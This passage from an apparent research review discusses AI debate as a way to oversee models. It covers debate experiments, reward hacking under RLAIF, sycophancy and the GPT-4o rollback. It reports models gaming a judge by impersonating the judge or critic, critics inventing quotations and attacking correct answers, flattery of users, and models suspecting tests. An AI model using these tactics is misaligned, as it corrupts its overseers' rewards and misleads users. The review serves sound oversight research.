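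The rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, a judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Leaving out the rebuttals reduced the estimated cost per puzzle with the Claude models from $1.55 to $0.76. A single independent critique may therefore be almost as good as a debate for labelling answers, though rebuttals could still be useful in training.

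Improving the judge can have much the same effect as adding a critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, its macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81. After debate it stayed at about 0.84, so the advantage of debate fell to 3.3 points. When they also used the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. A developer who can use a better judge may therefore gain little from debate. But a better judge isn't an option when the model in training is already stronger than any available judge.

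Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains. Adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution, didn't significantly help the judge in the larger Qwen pairing and made the judge in the smaller pairing perform worse.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show whether one would be enough, or whether both just reflect how capable the models are. The pairings without a clear gain could still have had a small one, of up to about 3 to 5 points.

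The experiment also depends on reliable answer keys. In an earlier test on another coding benchmark, debate seemed to make judges much worse: they accepted 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to unclear instructions and faulty tests, which could mark a reasonable program as wrong. An automated review later found at least one quality issue in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

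Models gave all the verdicts in these experiments, so a developer could use this kind of debate to label answers without paying human raters. Elasky and colleagues recommend first checking the critic and judge on a small set of examples with known answers, which people might have to provide. They leave open whether the method works for tasks such as creative writing, which have no automatic check. The results show that a critic can make a judge less likely to accept wrong answers, but not whether it makes the judge less likely to flatter someone, because the problems didn't include a user's opinion.

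### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether debate can counter a judge's wish to be agreed with. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. People with mainstream views could also be wrong. For example, someone who believes that masks work might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

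Each judge first gave an answer and said how confident they were. Then, for three rounds, either two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers or one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. In both cases, the models could cite reference sources and the judge could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the table shows how often the judge was right.

| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy | Difference in final accuracy (points) |
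|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | +10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | +15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | +4.7 |

Both groups became about 7 points more accurate after a debate. The figure in the last column is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point advantage for sceptics isn't statistically significant.

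In some consultancies, the adviser happened to argue for an answer the judge already believed, much as a sycophantic assistant would. When that answer was wrong, judges corrected it only 18.9% of the time, and mainstream judges only 9.3%. After a debate, mainstream judges corrected about 43% of their wrong answers. Hearing the opposing case therefore seems much better than hearing only agreement, although the 9.3% figure comes from just 43 sessions.

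An adviser who disagreed with the judge could be just as harmful. When the judge was right and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge gave up the correct answer about half the time. So judges didn't just favour advisers who agreed with them, but were also easy to mislead when nobody was there to point out the adviser's mistakes.

Debate helped mainly by protecting correct answers. Among judges who were at least 70% confident at the start, 13.1% of those who were right switched to a wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. Of those who were confident but wrong, 33.3% corrected themselves after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people are less likely to be talked out of a correct answer in a debate than by a single adviser, but not that debate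 is better at correcting firmly held false beliefs.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would give 0.25. Judges were overconfident in both cases.

These judges had opinions about a public controversy, but people may want agreement more when they are seeking praise for their own work or support in a quarrel. The advisers also didn't know what the judges believed, so they couldn't tailor their arguments to those beliefs, as a model trained to win debates might learn to do.

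Rahman and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the judge. In one version, they gave it the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of a person from the first study.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

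The judges with personas were the most accurate, but they weren't especially good imitations of people. After a debate, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges' verdicts 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. A model told to hold a belief may not hold it as firmly as a person would, so the persona judges' accuracy doesn't show that debate can overcome human bias. GPT-4o also played the debaters, so as a judge it may already have known many of the relevant facts. If the result holds up, it supports replacing human judges with models more than it supports using models to predict human verdicts.

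### Group discussion without a judge

Researchers also call it "debate" when several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The group's answer is the one most models give. There is no judge, and the models don't have to defend opposing sides. This removes an important safeguard, because a model that would have exposed a mistake can adopt it instead.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three models, drawn in different combinations from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on common-sense questions, MMLU exam questions and school maths problems. They compared each group's majority answer before and after two rounds of discussion.

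On the common-sense questions, discussion reduced accuracy in all ten combinations of models, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On MMLU, a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Some groups improved, particularly in maths, where a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, for instance, rose from 88.4% to 92.8%.

When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that the models were being sycophantic towards each other, so they told them that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. This didn't reliably help, and in many cases the models gave up more correct answers than before. The discussion prompt may have contributed, because it included instructions to treat the others' reasoning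 as advice and give an updated answer. The models were also fairly small, so stronger ones may keep their correct answers more often.

Judged debate can have a similar problem if the critic is free to agree. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all debates, usually after accepting the proposer's approach to the problem. Requiring the critic to oppose every solution would prevent this, but the critic would then have to invent objections to correct solutions.

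## Experiments that train models by debate

A debate that helps a judge at first may stop helping once the debaters learn from the verdicts. In training, the judge is usually a frozen language model, which developers don't update while the debaters learn. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of argument, reinforcement learning makes such arguments more common. Debate is meant to limit this problem, called reward hacking, by giving an opponent a reason to expose the flaw.

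### Training debaters to argue about stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the QuALITY stories. For each question, one copy defended the right answer and another a tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech, read the other's, and then gave a second speech. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, then chose an answer and gave its confidence.

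At each of its turns, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers played out the debate from both. The reward $r$ for a speech was the judge's average final confidence in that side. The researchers then used a variant of DPO in which the target probability of preferring speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ is

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

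with $\gamma = 7$ for debate. If one speech leads to a confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the target is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 80%. Ordinary DPO would treat the better speech as a plain winner, however small its lead. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the judge's confidence is enough to train on.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only supervised fine-tuning. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Consultants trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more convincing, winning 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

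Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while trained consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the arguments. Its verdicts on which debaters were stronger correlated closely with the training judge's (0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51). Some of what the consultants learned probably worked only on the judge used in their training.

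The researchers also varied what the judge read, which helps to separate the possible causes. These figures are averages over all stages of training:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage therefore came from reading a case for each answer. At most 2 points came from practice against an opponent and the chance to reply, which only debate provides.

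GPT-4 Turbo was also sycophantic as a judge. Before any fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Sycophancy does less damage in a debate, because the judge can't agree with both sides. The researchers reduced the sycophancy by fine-tuning the judge on human verdicts before training the debaters.

The researchers assigned the answers, so the model learned to argue for an answer it was given. But a chat assistant has to choose its own answer, and an accurate judge is useful in training only if the assistant's answers improve.

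### Training the model that gives the answer

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) took a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, much as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it.

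The policy played two roles, which the researchers call Alice and Bob. As Alice, it solved the problem and gave a final answer. As Bob, it read her solution and wrote a critique. Both could reason privately first. The judge then read the exchange and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. To get a smoother reward, the researchers sampled the judge's verdict eight times. If $r$ is the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, then

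$$R_{\text{Alice}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{Bob}} = 1 - r$$

If six of eight verdicts favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The rewards always add to 1, so either player can gain only at the other's expense. Reinforcement learning improved the policy in both roles at once.

They compared this with two ways of training Alice alone. In the plain RLAIF version, the same judge read her solution without a critique. In the RLVR version, a program compared her final answer with the answer key. The RLVR result is a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve. The other versions used the answer key only to measure progress.

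The main measure of the judge's quality was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \big(a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}}\big)\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, $p$ is the share of all answers that are correct, and $q$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

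Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 65 of her correct answers and 10 of her wrong ones. Her average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.63. Later she still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, so her average reward rises to 0.96 while the MCC falls to 0.20. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

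Under plain RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined. Under debate, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Plain RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise these peaks as the share of the gap between plain RLAIF and RLVR that debate closed:

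$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The 45% figure makes the gain sound larger than it is, because debate's peak was only about 2 points higher. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, which seems right. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when a model has reached its peak, so a method that stays near its peak is safer than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

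The statistical evidence that debate's peak was higher is somewhat weaker than the researchers' estimate of a 99.87% chance suggests. They acknowledge that the estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They also pooled three runs of plain RLAIF, four of debate with varying settings, and only one of RLVR.

Debate training was also slower because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking, so the critic may not explain all of the difference in timing.

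### What Alice learned to do to the judge

Under plain RLAIF, Alice learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or from Bob, who wasn't taking part. These comments appeared in about 90% of Alice's answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Alice also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

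These tricks had little to do with the particular problem, which may be why Alice could use them everywhere. In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems. With RLVR, performance was much better on the training problems than on new ones, while the gap was smaller with the judge's reward. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few prompts where the judge rewards flattery could affect a model's answers to many others.

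Alice didn't develop the same tricks in the debates, but still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. The researchers can't say exactly which kinds of reward hacking debate prevents, or why its accuracy levelled off below RLVR's.

Two simpler changes to plain RLAIF failed. In the first, the judge was shown two solutions and asked to pick the better one, which is the usual format for preference labels. This led to faster reward hacking because the judge often chose a solution for reasons other than correctness. In the second, Alice had to write short, numbered steps. This lowered its peak accuracy, and its performance then fell quickly.

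### Keeping the critic from winning every debate

Bob can hack the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favored length. In a companion post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. One possible reason is that if Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her right and wrong answers both earn close to nothing, so training does little to favor the right ones.

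Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for longer ones. Bob could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept the game balanced enough for Alice to learn, although at 150 words Bob's critiques became more aggressive and used bold text, and Bob occasionally dominated. However, explaining a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

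Telling Bob to be honest didn't work. His usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He learned to point out steps that Alice had in fact skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The reward encouraged him to object, since he got nothing for confirming a correct solution when all eight verdicts favoured Alice, but 0.125 for a quibble that changed one verdict. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest case against Alice, led to the same behaviour by the end of training.

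The reward also overcame instructions to mislead. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the usual peak. Evidently, Alice could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say, because a habit learned in training may be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

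Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's dishonesty is acceptable in principle because developers would keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. Bob can therefore argue as strongly as possible whatever the facts, like a defence lawyer. But they admit that his critiques were often silly, using capital letters and demanding that the judge find a "catastrophic" flaw. A critic who wins this way may have less reason to search for real errors.

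An additional experiment suggests that honest persuasion is hard to learn. The researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob when his own verdict on her solutions matched the answer key, and he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may be too hard to change or too noisy to learn from.

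### A weaker judge and another round

To see how much depends on the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could barely solve the problems itself. They also tried a longer debate in which Alice replies to Bob's critique before the verdict.

Plain RLAIF led to reward hacking faster with this judge. Debate helped, and debate with a reply from Alice helped more. With the reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy under the ordinary judge without a reply. The reply didn't help with the ordinary judge, which had stayed reliable anyway. Slower learning is a less likely explanation here, because both versions of debate trained more than one role.

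The arguments got worse. Facing the weak judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In her reply, Alice used bold text, capitals and accusations of her own. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it could compare both sides' claims, so the extra round improved the verdicts without making either player's arguments more honest.

Kenton and colleagues partly addressed the worry that two players who keep adapting to each other may never settle into stable play. They had each player compete against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both improved at first, then levelled off after about 40% of training, with no clear sign of cycling through the same strategies. That shows fairly stable play, though not the near-perfect play that the theory of debate assumes.

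### Why other experiments got different results

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent project that also trained models by debate on mathematics, but in which reward hacking got worse. The debaters were copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and one of the judges was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's answers improved, and with the weak judge they improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge rejected correct answers more and more often.

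The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Answers can improve while the judge becomes less accurate, because reinforcement learning compares answers with one another. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 81% of the time. After the critic becomes more aggressive, the judge accepts only 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are right about half the time. But a correct answer is now six times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the proposer still gains by being correct.

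A third study, from the research group Arcadia Alignment in 2026, approximated training by sampling many answers and selecting among them. For each of 28 questions, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The sampling cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it let them strengthen each player separately without training any model.

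If $J(a,c)$ is the judge's estimate that solution $a$ is correct after reading critique $c$, an ideal proposer facing an ideal critic would choose

$$\arg\max_a\, \min_c\, J(a,c)$$

which is the solution that best survives its most damaging critique. Suppose one solution scores 0.9 on its own but 0.2 after the worst critique, while another scores 0.7 and 0.6. Without a critic, the first would win. With one, the second would. The researchers used best-of-N sampling to move part of the way towards this ideal.

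On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the chosen solutions less accurate, a sign of reward hacking. Adding an untrained critic generally helped. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference overall. A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer worked better.

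A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little in most settings. Developers might therefore get much of the benefit by sampling a few critiques, without training a critic.

The effect was small on average but varied between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, typically when it could find an input on which the program failed. One program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a branching network. A weak critique gave no case where the formula was wrong, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the example of a centre with two branches of length one, claiming that the right answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

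The formula is wrong for that network, but the critic's figure is wrong too. The first move reaches one end, and from there it takes four moves on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The judge reached the right verdict after reading a faulty calculation. A critic that made the same kind of error about a correct program might be just as convincing.

The three studies differ in several ways that could affect the results:

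| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent project | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B, answering in one word |
| Tasks | Hard competition maths | Easier competition maths | 28 programming, puzzle and proof questions |
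| Debaters' reasoning | Private, at length | At most 768 tokens | No private reasoning |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise task difficulty. They say the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems, and think this is why the other researchers restricted its reasoning. A critic that can't think for long may find it easier to use harsh language than to find a mistake. The weaker judge probably matters too, since Bob also turned to bluffing when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge. Their word limit gave him less room to overwhelm it. The studies changed all these things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

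The disagreement about training the critic is harder to resolve. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than plain RLAIF, and they concluded that the critic has to learn along with Alice. Arcadia Alignment saw no measurable gain from a stronger critic, though it notes that its estimates are too noisy to detect a small benefit. Both could be right. Over a long training run, Alice can discover an argument that a fixed critic always misses, and only a critic that also learns could catch up. Best-of-N can select only from answers the model would already write, so it may never reach that stage. Earlier work by Elasky and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because they studied when a critic helps an untrained judge and trained neither player.

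There is even less evidence about more elaborate forms of debate. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and saw no clear learning. The models were small and the debates short, so this result is weak evidence about whether the method could work at a larger scale.

### How much human feedback the experiments used

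Kenton and colleagues used a judge model's verdicts as rewards, eight per debate, instead of human verdicts, so a training run could include far more debates than people could read. The experiment still depended indirectly on people, who designed the game, wrote the instructions and chose the word limits. The judge was also a released assistant whose training had drawn on human preferences.

The answer key also let the researchers see that plain RLAIF was failing while the reward looked excellent. They could have noticed some problems without a key, such as Bob winning almost every debate. But a developer who saw Alice's reward rise steadily on an advice task couldn't tell from the reward alone whether her advice was improving, and would have to pay people to check some of it.

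Arnesen and colleagues used human feedback more directly. They fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, and first trained the debaters on transcripts that included human debates. The two rounds of self-play that followed used 7,512 preference pairs each and needed no new human labels. Much as in ordinary RLHF, people judged a limited set of existing arguments, and a model trained on their verdicts judged the rest.

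Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to move further toward designing the rules, auditing the results and revising the game instead of judging each answer. They point out that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens, which makes quick human verdicts impractical. Debate reduces the need for human labels but uses more compute than plain RLAIF because it takes more training steps.

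### What the results say about sycophancy

The 2026 experiments measured correct answers and judges' errors. A limited search found no study in which researchers trained a model by debate in front of a judge and then tested the model for sycophancy. It also found no training of this kind on tasks without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues name sycophancy as one of the behaviours that reward hacking can produce, but leave studying it to future work.

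A maths problem involves no user who hopes for a particular answer, so Alice had no opportunity to defer to one. The behaviour Alice learned under plain RLAIF was aimed at the judge. Debate discouraged that behaviour, which gives some reason to hope that a critic could also discourage flattery, provided the judge recognises flattery once the critic points it out.

But Bob gains by attacking good answers as well as bad ones. In the poster example, he would attack an answer that endorsed the legend. If Alice corrected the legend, he might call her answer pedantic and unhelpful to a parent who only wanted a caption. Suppose that without a critique, the judge would score the endorsement 0.8 and the correction 0.6. If Bob's critiques lower these scores to 0.5 and 0.55, training favours the correction. If they lower both scores by 0.3, training still favours the endorsement by 0.2.

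Kenton and colleagues expect that on questions of taste or advice, a judge will find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or sycophantic arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by treating the judgments of a stronger model, kept out of training, as the correct answers. This could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not a preference for agreement that both models share, so researchers would first have to check the stronger model on cases where the user is known to be wrong.

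*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) measures sycophancy as how readily models in a group discussion echo one another, not how readily they agree with users. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without known answers, using records of discussions among several models, but those discussions have no judge.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) describes the training method closest to the problem of giving in to users. Two models answer a question independently and then discuss their disagreement, and a program explores how the conversation would have gone with other replies. A reply scores highly if it leads to correct answers later. In one example, a model that correctly names the singer Shirley Bassey scores highly for holding firm when the other suggests Paul McCartney, while a model that starts out wrong scores highly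 for accepting the correction. This rewards the behaviour a user would want when they object to an answer, but it requires questions with known answers, and the persuader is another model.

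## Deployed assistants and the people who use them

Developers of widely used assistants combine human feedback, model-written answers and model judges, and also track what users like. This makes the effect of any one method much harder to see than in an experiment. The best-documented failure, at OpenAI in 2025, involved users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

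OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described training in more detail. OpenAI first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it.

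The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A simple model with two signals shows how that can happen:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on users' ratings. OpenAI gave no weights in either account, so the numbers in this example are invented. The primary signal scores a correction of the Great Wall legend 0.5 higher than an endorsement, while users' ratings score the endorsement 1.5 higher. The correction leads by 0.3 when $w$ is 0.1, but the endorsement leads by 0.1 when $w$ is 0.3. If the model starts at 30% agreement and developers optimise hard ($\beta = 5$), agreement falls to about 9% with $w$ at 0.1 and rises to about 41% with $w$ at 0.3. The example shows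 that a modest change in the weights can reverse the result even if neither signal changes.

A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expected bias to be worst in that case. But the ratings may not be the only cause of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

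*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT. Lowe considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. He also thought the update was the first time OpenAI had used this kind of reward. In its first account, the company said it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, so the ratings may have entered earlier training in some other form.

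OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar signals. In an A/B test, a small group of users tries the new model, and the company compares their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update, and the automated evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to rely on the A/B results and automated evaluations.

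Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. It didn't propose replacing human feedback with a model's. The episode is good evidence against rewarding a model for immediate approval, but weaker evidence against human judgement in general, since only human testers sensed a problem before launch.

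### Model-made training data at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a more recent attempt to reduce sycophancy with model-generated data. Researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. After they removed repeat users, about 38,000 of the conversations were requests for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a quarrel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 automatically graded the conversations for undue praise and for unwillingness to speak frankly or hold a position.

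It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Users also pushed back more often when discussing relationships, in 21% of conversations versus an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. At those average rates, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships, most of the difference in sycophancy must have another cause, perhaps the one-sided accounts that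 Anthropic also mentions.

The researchers used these patterns to build synthetic scenarios, such as a user criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. This method combines synthetic prompts with AI feedback and covers open-ended advice, which most of the experiments in earlier sections left out.

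To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and forth under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described.

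People still wrote the constitution, chose relationships as the target, and checked some of the grader's decisions by hand. The test conversations came from users who had pressed a feedback button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. This kind of button can therefore help find failures even when its ratings aren't used as a reward.

OpenAI's accounts of the rollback describe a mix of reward signals, and Anthropic's study uses a single model to grade responses, with no opposing model to point out their faults. Neither describes debate as part of training, though either company may use it elsewhere.

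### What falling scores can show

Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. In that test, one Claude model played the user over dozens of exchanges, another graded the conversation, and people spot-checked the grades. The later halving was measured with a different test, so the two reductions can't be combined to estimate the total drop since Opus 4.1.

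Both results suggest real improvement, but neither shows that model-made data caused it. A developer may change the pretraining data, the human labels, the model judge and the written standards between two releases. A model with broader factual knowledge may also be less likely to accept a false claim. To isolate the effect of the synthetic scenarios, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the same model, one with them and one without. The company acknowledges that it has no such comparison and can't make causal claims.

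The published descriptions of training don't help much. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of the system card for Anthropic's newest models, found no meaningful difference between the card's section on training and those in earlier cards. An outsider who noticed a change in behaviour couldn't use such a summary to trace it to a change in training method.

The choice of test cases can also favour newer models. Anthropic's stress test used conversations in which older versions had already failed. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, so an older model might have done better on a second attempt or on a different set of difficult conversations. The test also used deliberately adverse conditions, so its rates are weak evidence of how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

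New releases don't always improve on related tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on user wellbeing that are broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. User wellbeing is a wider category than sycophancy, but a few favourable comparisons still don't establish a steady decline in sycophancy.

Developers run most of these tests themselves and often use their own models as graders. A grader that shares the tested model's tendency to reassure users may overlook it. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), two Claude models released in November 2026 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If such a model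 is more candid when it suspects a test, its sycophancy score will be too low. Using real conversations, as in the stress test, may reduce that risk.

Outside researchers can give the same prompts to competing products. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five developers, including their own employer, Meta, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%. Grading errors are unlikely to explain such large differences. The results show that a developer can release an assistant that rarely agrees inappropriately on this test, but they don't show which part of its training is responsible.

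### What the assistant knows about the user

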